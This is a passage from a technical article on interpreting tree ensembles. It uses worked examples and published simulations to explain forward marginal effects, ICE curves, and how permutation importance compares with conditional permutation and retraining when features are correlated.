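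No single step size is correct, but some are easier to defend. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend choosing one that is meaningful in context. For a patient's weight, one kilogram is a natural step, but five might be better if a doctor would expect no noticeable effect from one. When the context doesn't suggest a step, they suggest using one unit as recorded in the data or a measure of spread such as the standard deviation. The step should be large enough to cross some of the trees' splits and small enough to stay within the range of the data.

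A 10 percent increase adds 0.6 percentage points to a 6 percent interest rate and 2.4 points to a 24 percent rate. The average effect therefore combines small increases for low-rate loans with large increases for high-rate ones, and an analyst can't convert it into an effect per percentage point without going back to the individual rows.

Those rows would also help explain the boosted trees' reversal. Most loans may behave like the one above, with an output that peaks near the actual rate, but the same averages could arise without any loan behaving this way. If the outputs are shares of 2,000 loans, 1,064 loans start in the class. The 10 percent cut removes a net 648 of them, and the 10 percent increase removes a net 199. These could be 847 different loans, some leaving the class only when the rate falls and the rest only when it rises. Each loan's output would then respond to the rate in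 a consistent direction, but the average would still fall after both changes.

### A parabola with an average effect of zero

A simple formula shows how far an average can mislead. Let y = x², with x spread evenly between −5 and 5, and suppose a model has learned this curve perfectly. Raising x by 1 changes the prediction by

(x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1.

The change is −9 at x = −5 and +9 at x = 4. If we leave out the rows above 4, where the step would go beyond the data, the average of x is −0.5 and the average change is zero. A reader who treated this average as a coefficient would conclude that x has no effect, although x completely determines y.

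Permutation importance, by contrast, is high. Shuffling x replaces each prediction x² with the square of some other row's value. The expected squared error is then twice the variance of x², and this variance is 125 − (25/3)², or about 55.6. The error therefore rises from 0 to about 111, twice the error from always predicting the average of y. The two scores are compatible because the predictions depend heavily on x but have no overall upward or downward trend.

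A real forest would be inaccurate for the rows above 4. Scholbeck and colleagues trained one on this curve with random noise added, and the effects became irregular as soon as the step left the range of the data. A forest can't continue the curve because all its splits lie within the training data. Every value of x above 5 lands in the same leaves as the largest training values, so the prediction stays near 25. At x = 4.5, the prediction of a forest that was accurate inside the range would change by about 4.75 instead of the true 10. At x = 5, it would not change at all, although the true change is 11.

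If we include these rows, the average change is 1 for the true curve and about 0.47 for the idealized forest, but both averages are zero if we exclude them. The fmeffects package can exclude such rows automatically and report how many it dropped. In the bicycle example, raising the temperature by 5 degrees Celsius takes 48 of the 731 days outside the observed range. However, the package checks each feature separately, so it would keep a winter day with a temperature that occurs only in summer.

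The package's straight-line check, which Scholbeck and colleagues call the non-linearity measure, equals

1 − ∫ (f − s)² / ∫ (f − m)²,

where f is the prediction along the step, s is the straight line between the step's two ends, m is the average prediction, and both integrals run from the start of the step to its end. For the parabola, the measure is 0.99 at x = 3, where the curve is nearly straight over one unit. At x = −0.5 it is −5. The step there runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the prediction dips and returns to where it started, and the change of zero conceals the dip.

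The measure is a good check on a single row, but it can't detect when effects cancel across rows. Most steps along the parabola score close to 1, both the downward steps on the left and the upward steps on the right, so the average score can be high even when the average effect is meaningless.

### Two inputs at once

Changing one feature at a time can also miss interactions between features. For example, if a model multiplies two features, f = x₁ · x₂, and both start at zero, raising either one alone by 1 leaves the prediction at zero, but raising both by 1 moves it to 1.

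In every row, raising x₁ alone by 1 changes the prediction by x₂, and raising x₂ alone by 1 changes it by x₁, but raising both by 1 changes it by x₁ + x₂ + 1. The extra 1 is the interaction between the two features, and neither single change includes it. If both features average zero and are independent, the two single effects average zero while the joint effect averages 1. The non-linearity measure doesn't detect the interaction either, because the model is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂.

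Forward marginal effects can handle this case, since h can change several features together. Löwe and colleagues changed two features at once in their forest for bicycle rentals. Raising the temperature by 5 degrees adds 307 predicted rentals a day on average, and lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points adds 108. Making both changes adds 414, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They conclude that, on average, there is no additional interaction.

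The near-perfect sum for bicycles is an average, so it is compatible with strong interactions that increase rentals on some days and reduce them on others. For example, if a third feature multiplied the other two, as in x₁ · x₂ · x₃, the extra effect of raising x₁ and x₂ together would be x₃. If x₃ averages zero and is independent of the others, this extra effect also averages zero, even though it could be large in every row. The average non-linearity measure for the joint change is only 0.36, so a straight line also poorly describes what happens between the start and end of the step.

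Testing all combinations of features soon becomes impractical. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, each with its own choice of step sizes. It is usually easier to change one feature and check whether its effect differs between rows.

### One curve for each row

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. For each row, the analyst tries many values of one feature, keeps the other features fixed, and plots the predictions as a curve. A forward marginal effect is the vertical distance between two points on that curve. The average of all the curves is the partial dependence curve, an older tool that analysts often plot alone.

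Partial dependence is enough to rescue the parabola, because the average curve is itself a parabola. It doesn't rescue interactions. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 artificial rows in which the outcome was

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · (1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise,

with all three features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome falls by 5 for each unit of x₂ when x₃ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. They trained boosted trees on the data and found that the partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat. The ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling, in nearly straight lines.

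A feature's ICE curves are parallel when it has the same effect in every row, and they differ in shape when it interacts with another feature. The curves often start at such different heights that their shapes are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to start at the same point. They mark each row's actual value on its curve too, which shows how much of the curve lies away from the data.

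In their medical example, they trained Bayesian additive regression trees, another kind of tree ensemble, on data from 156 patients in a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was the patient's score on a standard depression scale after 15 weeks. Switching the treatment made no difference to the prediction on average, but it changed the predictions for individual patients by anything from −3 to +3 points, nearly 20 percent of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

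A flexible model trained on 156 people could produce such differences by chance. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also lists noise, overfitting and limited data as possible sources of apparent differences between patients. To check whether chance could explain the differences, Goldstein and colleagues created 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on each, and mixed the real chart in with the 19 others. If the real data contained no interaction, a viewer would pick out the real chart only one time in 20. They judged the chart from the depression trial clearly identifiable. When they applied the test to a neural network trained on wine ratings, the real chart was easy to confuse with an artificial one.

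With thousands of rows, a chart of every curve becomes unreadable, so a single number for the spread is more practical. One option is the standard deviation of the forward marginal effects, which fmeffects prints next to the average. For a 1-degree rise in temperature, the bicycle forest's predictions rise by an average of 58 rentals, with a standard deviation of 165, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular day. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the spread over a feature's whole range by taking the variance of the row-by-row effects at each value of the feature, averaging these variances, and taking the square root. A score of zero means the feature has the same effect in every row.

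### Averages within subgroups

An analyst can also average the effect within a few groups of similar rows, which gives more detail than one average for everyone and less than one curve per row. Scholbeck and colleagues find the groups with a decision tree, fitted to the forward marginal effect rather than the outcome so that its splits separate rows with different effects. On the parabola, the best single split is at x = −0.5. The average effect is −4.5 to the left of the split and +4.5 to the right, while the overall average is zero.

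For the bicycle forest, Löwe and colleagues set the number of groups to two, and the method split the days at about 16 degrees. An extra 5 degrees raises predicted rentals by 728 on cooler days and lowers them by 196 on warmer days. The overall average, an increase of 307, has the wrong sign for warmer days and is less than half the effect on cooler days. The company could use this difference when planning how many bicycles to put out.

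The groups are still mixed. The split reduced the standard deviation of the effects from 611 across all days to 437 in one group and 355 in the other. Both figures are well above 196, so extra warmth probably increases the predicted rentals on many of the warmer days. More splits would make the groups more uniform, but also smaller and less stable. Löwe and colleagues warn that groups found this way can change considerably with the data.

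The search can also miss groups because the tree considers one split at a time. When the model is x₁ · x₂, the effect of raising x₁ is x₂, and the tree finds the right group boundary on its first split. When the model is x₁ · x₂ · x₃, the effect is x₂ · x₃. If x₂ and x₃ are independent and centered on zero, splitting on either one gives two groups whose average effects are still zero. The tree may stop there, although splitting on both would separate the positive effects from the negative ones. An analyst who finds no useful groups should check the spread of the effects before trusting the overall average.

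Scholbeck and colleagues tested the stability of one split using ratings of 4,898 Portuguese white wines. Their model was a support vector machine, which doesn't use trees. Raising a wine's pH by 0.3 had an average effect of about zero on its predicted rating, but the effect was +0.12 for wines with up to 11.4 percent alcohol and −0.39 for stronger wines. They repeated the search for a split on 500 random subsets of the data and got the same one every time.

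They compare this result with the neural network that Goldstein and colleagues had trained on white wine ratings, and describe the two interactions as similar. Both models treat weak and strong wines differently, but in opposite directions. In the neural network, a higher pH goes with a higher predicted rating for strong wines and a lower one for weak wines. The 500 repetitions couldn't have revealed this disagreement, because they tested only how reliably the search divides up the effects in one trained model.

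## A simulation with known coefficients: why correlated features get inflated scores

Nobody knows the true effect of pH on wine ratings, so we cannot tell which of the two models was right about it. With simulated data, the analyst writes the formula behind the outcome and can compare each feature's score with its known coefficient. Such tests have shown that permutation importance scores from a random forest can be too high for correlated features.

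### Breiman's out-of-bag shuffle

We can write permutation importance, the rise in error after a shuffle, as a formula. For a model f, a table of N rows, a loss L such as squared error, and a random reordering π of the rows, the score of feature j is

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j taken from row π(i))) − (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Leo Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced the score and a way to compute it without a separate test set. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37 percent of the rows, called the tree's out-of-bag rows. After growing a tree, Breiman's program shuffles one feature's values among these rows and runs the rows down the tree. At the end, each row gets the class that wins the most votes among the trees that didn't train on it. The score is the percentage increase in misclassified rows.

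Breiman used a forest to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

The results were less clear in a second example, on diabetes. The eighth feature had the second-highest score, but adding it to the top feature reduced the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 percent. Adding the sixth feature instead, which had a lower score, reduced it to 26.4 percent. Breiman attributed this to the eighth feature carrying some of the same information as the top one. He described the approach as "only a beginning".

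### Training rows and held-out rows

An analyst can compute the score on the training rows or on held-out rows, and the choice matters when a model has memorized noise. Suppose a tree has used a column of random numbers to fit its training rows perfectly. Shuffling that column in the training rows ruins the fit, so the column seems important. The column never helped the tree predict held-out rows, so shuffling it there does little harm on average.

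The *Titanic* example in the scikit-learn documentation shows this effect. The random-number column ranks higher on the training rows than on the test rows, which confirms that the forest can overfit with it. The documentation suggests repeating the comparison with at least ten training rows per leaf, which limits overfitting. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar test with 100 artificial rows and a growing number of useless features. Training-row scores from overfitted models were biased, especially for the useless features.

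Held-out scores are therefore the better guide to which features help with new cases. Training scores are still useful for comparison, since a feature that matters only on the training rows may be a source of overfitting (*Boosted decision trees*, 2022). It also makes sense to check the model's accuracy first because, as scikit-learn warns, a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

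Shuffled rows can be unrealistic even when they come from held-out data. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from telescopes that record faint flashes of light in the atmosphere. One feature, the density of an image, is the logarithm of its size divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling density alone produces rows that no telescope could record, because their density doesn't match their size, width and length.

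### Twice the squared coefficient times the variance

For a linear model, we can work out the score by hand. Suppose the outcome is

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e,

where e is random noise with an average of zero whatever the features are, and the model has learned the coefficients exactly. Its ordinary error in each row is then e. Now replace xⱼ with a value xⱼ′ from a randomly chosen row. All the other terms cancel, and the error becomes e + bⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′). Its square is

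e² + 2e·bⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′) + bⱼ²(xⱼ − xⱼ′)².

The first part was there before the shuffle, and the second averages zero. In the third, the average squared difference between two independent draws of xⱼ is twice its variance. The expected score is therefore

2 · bⱼ² · Var(xⱼ).

This formula has no correlation term, so with the coefficients fixed, x₁ gets the same score whether it is unrelated to x₂ or almost a copy of it.

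Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) proved a more general version in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. If the outcome is a sum of curves, one for each feature, then each feature's score is twice the variance of its curve. The parabola is a case with one curve, and its score was twice the variance of x².

Software doesn't always compute this quantity. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found three definitions in four popular packages. Scikit-learn measures the whole forest's error on a test set. The R package ranger measures each tree's rise in error on its out-of-bag rows and averages the rises. The package randomForestSRC shuffles the feature separately for each tree but averages the trees' predictions before measuring the error. A row's prediction then reflects an average of many borrowed values instead of one, so if the trees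 had learned the linear formula, the score would be only about bⱼ² · Var(xⱼ), half as large.

Bénard and colleagues proved that the versions don't all approach the same quantity as the data grow, and that their limits include a term that increases with the dependence between features. They also question dividing each score by its standard deviation, as the older R package randomForest does. For a useless feature, that standard deviation is close to zero, so the divided score can be large. An analyst who reports permutation importance should therefore name the package.

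### Ten features, two of them linked

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, ran a test they credit to Giles Hooker and colleagues. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and its score in a perfect linear model is its squared coefficient divided by 6. The first two features are either independent of each other or correlated at 0.9, and the other eight are always independent.

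The last column of the table uses the linked version. It gives the difference in average outcome between rows in the upper and lower halves of a feature's range.

| Feature | Coefficient | Score in a perfect linear model | Upper half minus lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ (linked) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.94 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.40 |
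| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.60 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

They trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on 2,000 rows, tested them on 2,000 new ones, and averaged the results of 50 such runs. The regression and the neural network explained about 99 percent of the variation in the outcome, while the forest explained 85 percent.

When x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, the scores from all three models agreed with the theory. When their correlation was 0.9, the regression and the neural network still scored the pair close to 0.167, but the forest gave the pair higher scores and ranked them higher. They can rank above x₉, whose coefficient is a fifth larger.

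0.167 may not be the right target. Borgonovo and colleagues prefer 0.033, because they want to credit x₁ only for information that x₂ lacks. By that standard, even the linear regression's score is five times the target. The forest's score is too high by both standards.

The last column of the table helps explain why. When a tree tests whether x₁ is above 0.5, it also sorts the rows by x₂, because the two rise together. The average outcomes on either side of this split differ by 0.94, more than for the same test on x₁₀, even though x₁₀ has the largest coefficient. The program therefore tends to split on x₁ and x₂ early and often. A feature with few splits gets coarse averages, which understate its effect. The many splits on x₁ and x₂ remove most of that understatement for the pair, but the effect of x₉ is still understated.

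The inflation grows with the correlation. In the *TRIP* simulations (Foote and Krizanc, 2025), a correlation of 0.75 inflated forest scores considerably, but one of 0.25 barely did.

More data helps only slowly. With a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 rows contain on average 0.13 rows with x₁ in its lowest quarter and x₂ in its highest. Shuffling puts about 125 rows there. An analyst would need about 150,000 rows to get ten real ones in that corner.

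### How trees fill an empty corner

A simpler case with two features shows what happens to those 125 rows. Let the outcome equal x₁, and let x₂ follow x₁ so closely that the training rows lie along the diagonal of a square, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Since x₂ has no effect on the outcome, its score should be zero.

Suppose a tree first tests whether x₁ is above 0.5. For the rows that pass, the next test could use either x₁ or x₂, since both sort the training rows equally well and a forest often has only one available at a given split. Suppose it uses x₂ and tests whether it is above 0.75. Rows that fail this second test lie between 0.5 and 0.75 on the diagonal, so their leaf predicts 0.625. Rows that pass lie between 0.75 and 1, and their leaf predicts 0.875.

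For a row at (0.9, 0.9), the tree predicts 0.875, close to the true outcome of 0.9. Shuffling x₂ might move the row to (0.9, 0.1), in the empty lower right corner of the square. The outcome is still 0.9, but the row now fails the second test, so the tree predicts 0.625, the average outcome of training rows far away on the diagonal. The corner shares a leaf with those rows only because it had no training rows of its own to cause another split. The error rises from 0.025 to 0.275, which adds to x₂'s importance.

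Averaging many trees doesn't remove the problem. If half the trees sorted rows only by x₁ and the other half only by x₂, the forest's prediction would be close to (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is correct on the diagonal. But shuffling either feature would then give a score of about 0.042, so the two would rank equally, when x₁ should score 0.167 and x₂ should score zero.

Predicting at combinations of values with few or no examples in the training data is extrapolation. Each value in (0.9, 0.1) is ordinary by itself, so checking one feature at a time, as fmeffects does, would miss the extrapolation.

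Shuffling the sex column in a table of medical records creates pregnant men. A tree that tests for pregnancy first may not test sex on that branch, so the shuffle won't change its prediction for a pregnant patient. A tree that tests sex first gains no accuracy by testing for pregnancy among men, so if the shuffle relabels that patient as male, the tree will predict as it would for any other man. Both trees can be equally accurate for real patients. The score for sex therefore depends partly on the order of the tests, and the data contain no pregnant men to show which order predicts better for them.

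### Larger errors in other models, and the opposite complaint

Even when a forest extrapolates, its predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes, because its leaves predict averages. Other models lack this limit, as Borgonovo and colleagues found with the Boston housing data (506 rows and 13 features). Their most accurate model of three was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the zoning feature, ZN, raised the model's average squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. When they permitted only values that were plausible given the other features, the error rose by 0.72.

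The random forest's scores on the same data changed much less. The neural network's scores changed by an amount in between, with one about four times as high under free shuffling. But in the ten-feature test, only the forest inflated the pair's scores. An analyst can't tell from the type of model alone how much shuffling will distort the scores.

*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) argues that correlation makes scores too low because correlated features mask each other. Shuffling one of them hardly reduces the forest's accuracy, since the forest can still get much of the same information from the others.

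The two complaints are compatible because they hold different things constant. The ten-feature test keeps the coefficients at 1 while the correlation rises. Gregorutti and colleagues instead keep each feature's correlation with the outcome constant. For two features that each have a correlation of t with the outcome and c with each other, all with a variance of 1, the score in a perfect linear model is

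2 · (t / (1 + c))².

With t = 0.5, the score is 0.50 when the features are unrelated and 0.14 when c is 0.9. An independent third feature with a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome would score 0.32, higher than either of them when c is 0.9. The scores fall because the two features share more of the same signal as c rises, so their coefficients shrink. This happens even in a perfect model, without any extrapolation, so a forest's score for a correlated feature can be too high for one purpose and too low for another.

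### When a small step is safer

Shuffling a feature can move a value from one end of its range to the other. A pseudo-coefficient computed with a small step is usually less affected by extrapolation, because each row stays close to its original values.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, base an importance score on this idea. Their method divides a feature's range into short intervals, moves each row only between the two ends of its own interval, and adds up the resulting small changes in the prediction along the range. In a linear model, the score doesn't depend on the correlation between features. Zhu and Apley count this as an advantage over scores that use only plausible replacement values, because those scores can shrink almost to zero for an important feature. They consider this problem just as serious as extrapolation.

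Borgonovo and colleagues tried two scores built from such small steps on the ten-feature test. The first averages the squared change in prediction per unit of the feature. It gave the linked pair the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient. The second averages the squared changes without dividing by the step size, and its values and ranking were both far from their targets, so small steps aren't enough if the changes are combined badly.

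Whether a step is small depends on how much the feature varies among rows that match on the other features. In the ten-feature test, x₁ has an overall standard deviation of 0.29, but typically only about 0.13 among rows with the same x₂. A step of 0.05 keeps most rows among the real data, while a step of one overall standard deviation, as in auto_ml, is more than twice the typical spread and moves many rows well outside the data.

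If one feature is an exact function of others, as density is in the telescope data, changing it alone creates an impossible image, however small the step. Small steps also don't help when a forest has divided an effect between two correlated features. In the forest that predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2, the pseudo-coefficient would still be about 0.5 for each feature, although the true coefficients are 1 and 0.

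### TRIP: testing whether a shuffle forces extrapolation

Analysts can avoid impossible rows by shuffling only among similar rows or by retraining the model without the feature, but both take much more computation. Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) to show when the extra work is necessary.

The test works because a tree's prediction depends only on the training rows in one leaf. If those rows are far from the row being predicted, the tree is extrapolating. In the two-feature example, the row at (0.9, 0.9) is about 0.04 from the center of its leaf's training rows. Shuffling moves it to (0.9, 0.1), where it lands in a leaf whose training rows center on (0.625, 0.625), about 0.59 away.

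TRIP turns these distances into a test as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each row, find the average distance to all the training rows that share a leaf with it, across all trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column instead.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first in each row, and average the differences.
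5. Randomly swap the two distances within rows many times, and count how often the swapped data give a more extreme average. That share is the p-value.

The random column is a baseline because it is independent of everything else. Shuffling it produces rows that could have occurred, so the distances shouldn't increase. A low p-value for a real feature means that shuffling it puts rows farther from the training data in their leaves than chance would explain.

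Foote and Krizanc tried the test on artificial data with 500 rows and eight features, each with a coefficient of 1. In the first version, two features had a correlation of 0.75 and the other six were independent. They generated the data ten times and shuffled each feature 25 times. For the correlated pair, the p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. For the independent features, the median p-value was well above 0.5.

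In the second version, the first two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, so a correlation table would not reveal the problem. But the points (sine, cosine) all lie on a circle, and shuffling moves most of them off it. TRIP detected this too. In another version, three features had a correlation of 0.75 with one another and three had a correlation of 0.25. The test flagged the first group, while the p-values for the second fell between those of the first group and the independent features.

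To decide whether a score was inflated, Foote and Krizanc compared it with a conditional score, which shuffles values only among similar rows. This comparison makes the evidence for inflation look somewhat stronger than it is. In their first version, the linked features have a variance of 1, so a perfect linear model would give each of them an ordinary score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875. The ordinary score would therefore be more than twice the conditional one even without extrapolation error.

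A version with two groups of three correlated features and two independent features, all with the same variance and coefficient, gives clearer evidence. A perfect linear model would score all eight equally, but the forest's permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, and the conditional score ranked them first.

They also applied TRIP to 178 Italian wines, which a forest sorted into three grape varieties using 13 chemical and visual properties. The ordinary and conditional scores differed most for proline, flavonoids, color intensity and alcohol. These four features also had much lower p-values than ash and malic acid, whose scores the shuffle did not greatly inflate. So the features with the most doubtful scores were among those an analyst would be most likely to report as important.

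TRIP stops working when there are many features, because distances between rows become too similar to compare. In tests with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of linked features rose as Foote and Krizanc increased the number of features from 10 to 250, so the test missed extrapolation that it would have detected with fewer features. Their remedy is to combine the features into a few summary variables first. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven combinations this way. Three showed signs of extrapolation, but with only 34 test patients the result was far from conclusive. It also applies to combinations of genes, so it doesn't give a reliable score for any single gene.

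A low p-value shows that a shuffle causes extrapolation, but not how large the resulting error in the score is. With enough rows, even a slight increase in distance will produce a low p-value. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05, since mild extrapolation can matter when several features have nearly the same score.

### A true score for inputs that never occur

A defender of permutation importance can reply that the score is still correct, because the forest that predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2 does depend on x₂. Zhu and Apley, who want to avoid extrapolation, also treat the trained model as a fixed function to be described. In their view, if the model is poor, the fault lies with the model and not with the method used to describe it.

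This reply is correct, and in some settings it is useful. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that normally agree, and the second sensor gets stuck at 0.1. The forest will then receive rows like (0.9, 0.1), and its predictions for them will be badly wrong. An operator who had seen a high score for x₂ would have known that the model depends on both sensors. A high score is also useful to someone who plans to separately control two features that have always moved together.

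If the model will never receive the unrealistic rows that shuffling creates, the score is much less useful. Suppose two forests make identical predictions for every real patient, but one splits on sex before pregnancy and the other splits on pregnancy before sex. Shuffling the sex column can give them different scores, each accurate for its own forest. But the difference comes entirely from their predictions for pregnant men, so it is irrelevant to their predictions for patients in the clinic.

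## Hourly bicycle rentals: how conditional permutation and retraining change the ranking

Scores that avoid unrealistic rows can rank features very differently from ordinary permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, compared the two kinds of ranking on an hourly version of the Washington bicycle data. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals from 14 features and computed each feature's out-of-bag permutation importance. Then they shuffled one feature at a time, trained a new forest on the altered data, and measured how much less accurate it was than the original.

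Many features ranked about the same on both lists, but temperature was important by ordinary permutation and quite unimportant after retraining. An analyst who used the permutation list to choose a few features for further work might have kept temperature and left out the year. Hooker and Mentch warn that this could harm the later analysis.

Both rankings can be correct. Temperature ranks high under permutation because the original forest depends on that column for its splits, so shuffling the values makes its predictions worse. Some of the added error may come from extrapolation, since a shuffle can give a January night the temperature of a July afternoon. Temperature ranks low under retraining because a new forest can do nearly as well without the real temperatures, probably by getting most of the same information from the month and the "feels like" temperature, which are also in the data.

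Which ranking an analyst needs depends on the decision. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, give the example of a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease and can use only one. If the test will be used alone, the company should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease. If clinics already use an older test and will keep it, the company should choose the one that adds more to the older test, and this may be a different choice. Retraining importance suits the second decision. Ordinary permutation importance is closer to the first, but it doesn't measure how well a feature predicts alone, because the model still uses the other features.

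### Shuffling among similar rows

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's values only with values that are plausible given the other features in the same row. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) proposed a version for forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They explain the need for it with Silber and Rosenbaum's research on hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery seemed to have more deaths, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ill the patients were.

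Shuffling complication rates across all hospitals breaks their link with both deaths and severity of illness. Breaking either link can reduce a forest's accuracy, so complications could get a high score even if they add nothing to what severity already shows. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls such a score "not outright wrong", because importance has several definitions, but warns that it may surprise people used to regression coefficients. Shuffling only among hospitals with similarly ill patients preserves the link with severity.

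With many features, few rows match exactly, so Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own splits to define similar rows:

1. For each tree, measure the accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the features to condition on. Strobl and colleagues used those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
3. Find every value at which the tree splits one of those features, and extend each split across the whole dataset to form a grid.
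4. Shuffle the feature of interest only among out-of-bag rows in the same cell of the grid, and measure the accuracy again.
5. Average the loss of accuracy over all the trees.

In the bicycle data, one cell might contain the hours from June to August with a "feels like" temperature above 25 degrees. Conditional permutation would then shuffle temperatures only among those hours.

Strobl and colleagues tried the method on 310 short protein fragments. Their forest used 104 chemical properties to predict whether a fragment would bind to another molecule. The top-ranked properties stood out under both kinds of shuffle, but the order of lower-ranked properties changed slightly. Polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th, overtaking two properties of the eighth position that are correlated with influential features.

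Debeer and Strobl point out that conditioning on every other feature would leave so few rows in each cell that the shuffle would have little effect. Their R package, permimp, therefore lets the analyst set how strongly another feature must be associated with the shuffled one before the program conditions on it. A higher threshold brings the score closer to ordinary permutation importance. But Zhu and Apley note that if the analyst conditions on many features and makes the cells wide enough to hold several rows each, the shuffle may still cause extrapolation.

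### Training the model again

Retraining importance doesn't require deciding which rows are similar. The simplest version, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), drops the feature, retrains the model, and records the increase in error. Hooker and Mentch shuffled the feature before retraining instead of dropping it. The shuffled column contains no useful information, but it keeps the number of features the same, which makes the old and new forests easier to compare.

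Either way, the new model doesn't have to extrapolate, because it never learns to rely on the link that the shuffle breaks. But retraining requires at least one new model per feature, or 14 new forests for the bicycle data. Two forests trained on identical data also differ slightly by chance, so a small score may reflect only that variation. The result describes what the training procedure can achieve without the feature, which may be of little use to someone checking a model already in service.

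Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, also point out that when the data contain only a weak signal, adding a shuffled column can improve a model's accuracy, even though the column is pure noise. A change in accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't always come from the information in the feature. They recommend combining the two approaches by replacing the feature with values that are plausible given the other features and then retraining. They call this "essentially the gold standard", but it also takes the most work.

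### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

A small example shows how far apart the scores can be. Let the outcome be

y = x₁ + x₂ + e,

where e is random noise, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features (with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1) that have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a model has learned both coefficients exactly.

*Ordinary permutation* gives x₁ a score of twice its squared coefficient times its variance, which is 2.0.

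*Conditional permutation* changes only the part of x₁ that x₂ can't predict. We can write x₁ as 0.9x₂ + r, where r is independent of x₂ and has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A plausible replacement for x₁ keeps 0.9x₂ and takes r from another row. The average squared difference between two independent draws of r is twice its variance, so the score is 0.38.

*Dropping x₁ and retraining* gives a model that uses only x₂. Since x₁ averages 0.9x₂, the best prediction is now 1.9x₂. This prediction omits r, so the squared error rises by 0.19. Conditional permutation raises the error by twice as much because it replaces r with a wrong value instead of omitting it.

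*Shuffling x₁ and retraining* also gives about 0.19, because with enough data the new model learns a coefficient close to zero for the shuffled column. (Hooker and Mentch's theorem, as printed, makes this score twice as large as the one for dropping, but their proof makes the two equal.)

If we add an independent third feature with a coefficient of 0.5 and a variance of 1, it scores 0.5 by ordinary permutation, far below x₁. It scores 0.5 again by conditional permutation and 0.25 by dropping and retraining, and both methods rank it above x₁. Temperature and the year may have swapped ranks in the bicycle data for the same reason.

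These calculations also help interpret a simulation by Strobl and colleagues. They generated 500 datasets in which four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another and the rest were independent. Ordinary permutation greatly overestimated the importance of the correlated features. With conditional permutation, two correlated features with coefficients of 5 scored almost the same as two independent features with coefficients of −5, which the researchers counted as a success. But in a perfect model, strict conditional permutation would give the correlated pair only about 13 percent of the independent pair's score. The grid was probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed, and the forest's tendency to split on correlated features may also have raised their scores.

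Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010). With three or eight candidate features at each split, conditional permutation gave independent features higher scores than correlated features with equally strong effects. The independent features' scores also varied widely across datasets, and the researchers suspect that their larger trees were the cause. Larger trees also make finer grids, which should bring the scores closer to those from the strict version.

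### When two useful features both score near zero

Conditional permutation and retraining measure only the information that a feature adds to the others. As two features become more alike, each one's score falls toward zero, however useful they are together. The table gives the scores for x₁ in the two-feature example at several correlations, and the score for dropping both features.

| Correlation | Ordinary permutation | Conditional permutation | Drop x₁ and retrain | Drop both and retrain |
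|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.80 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

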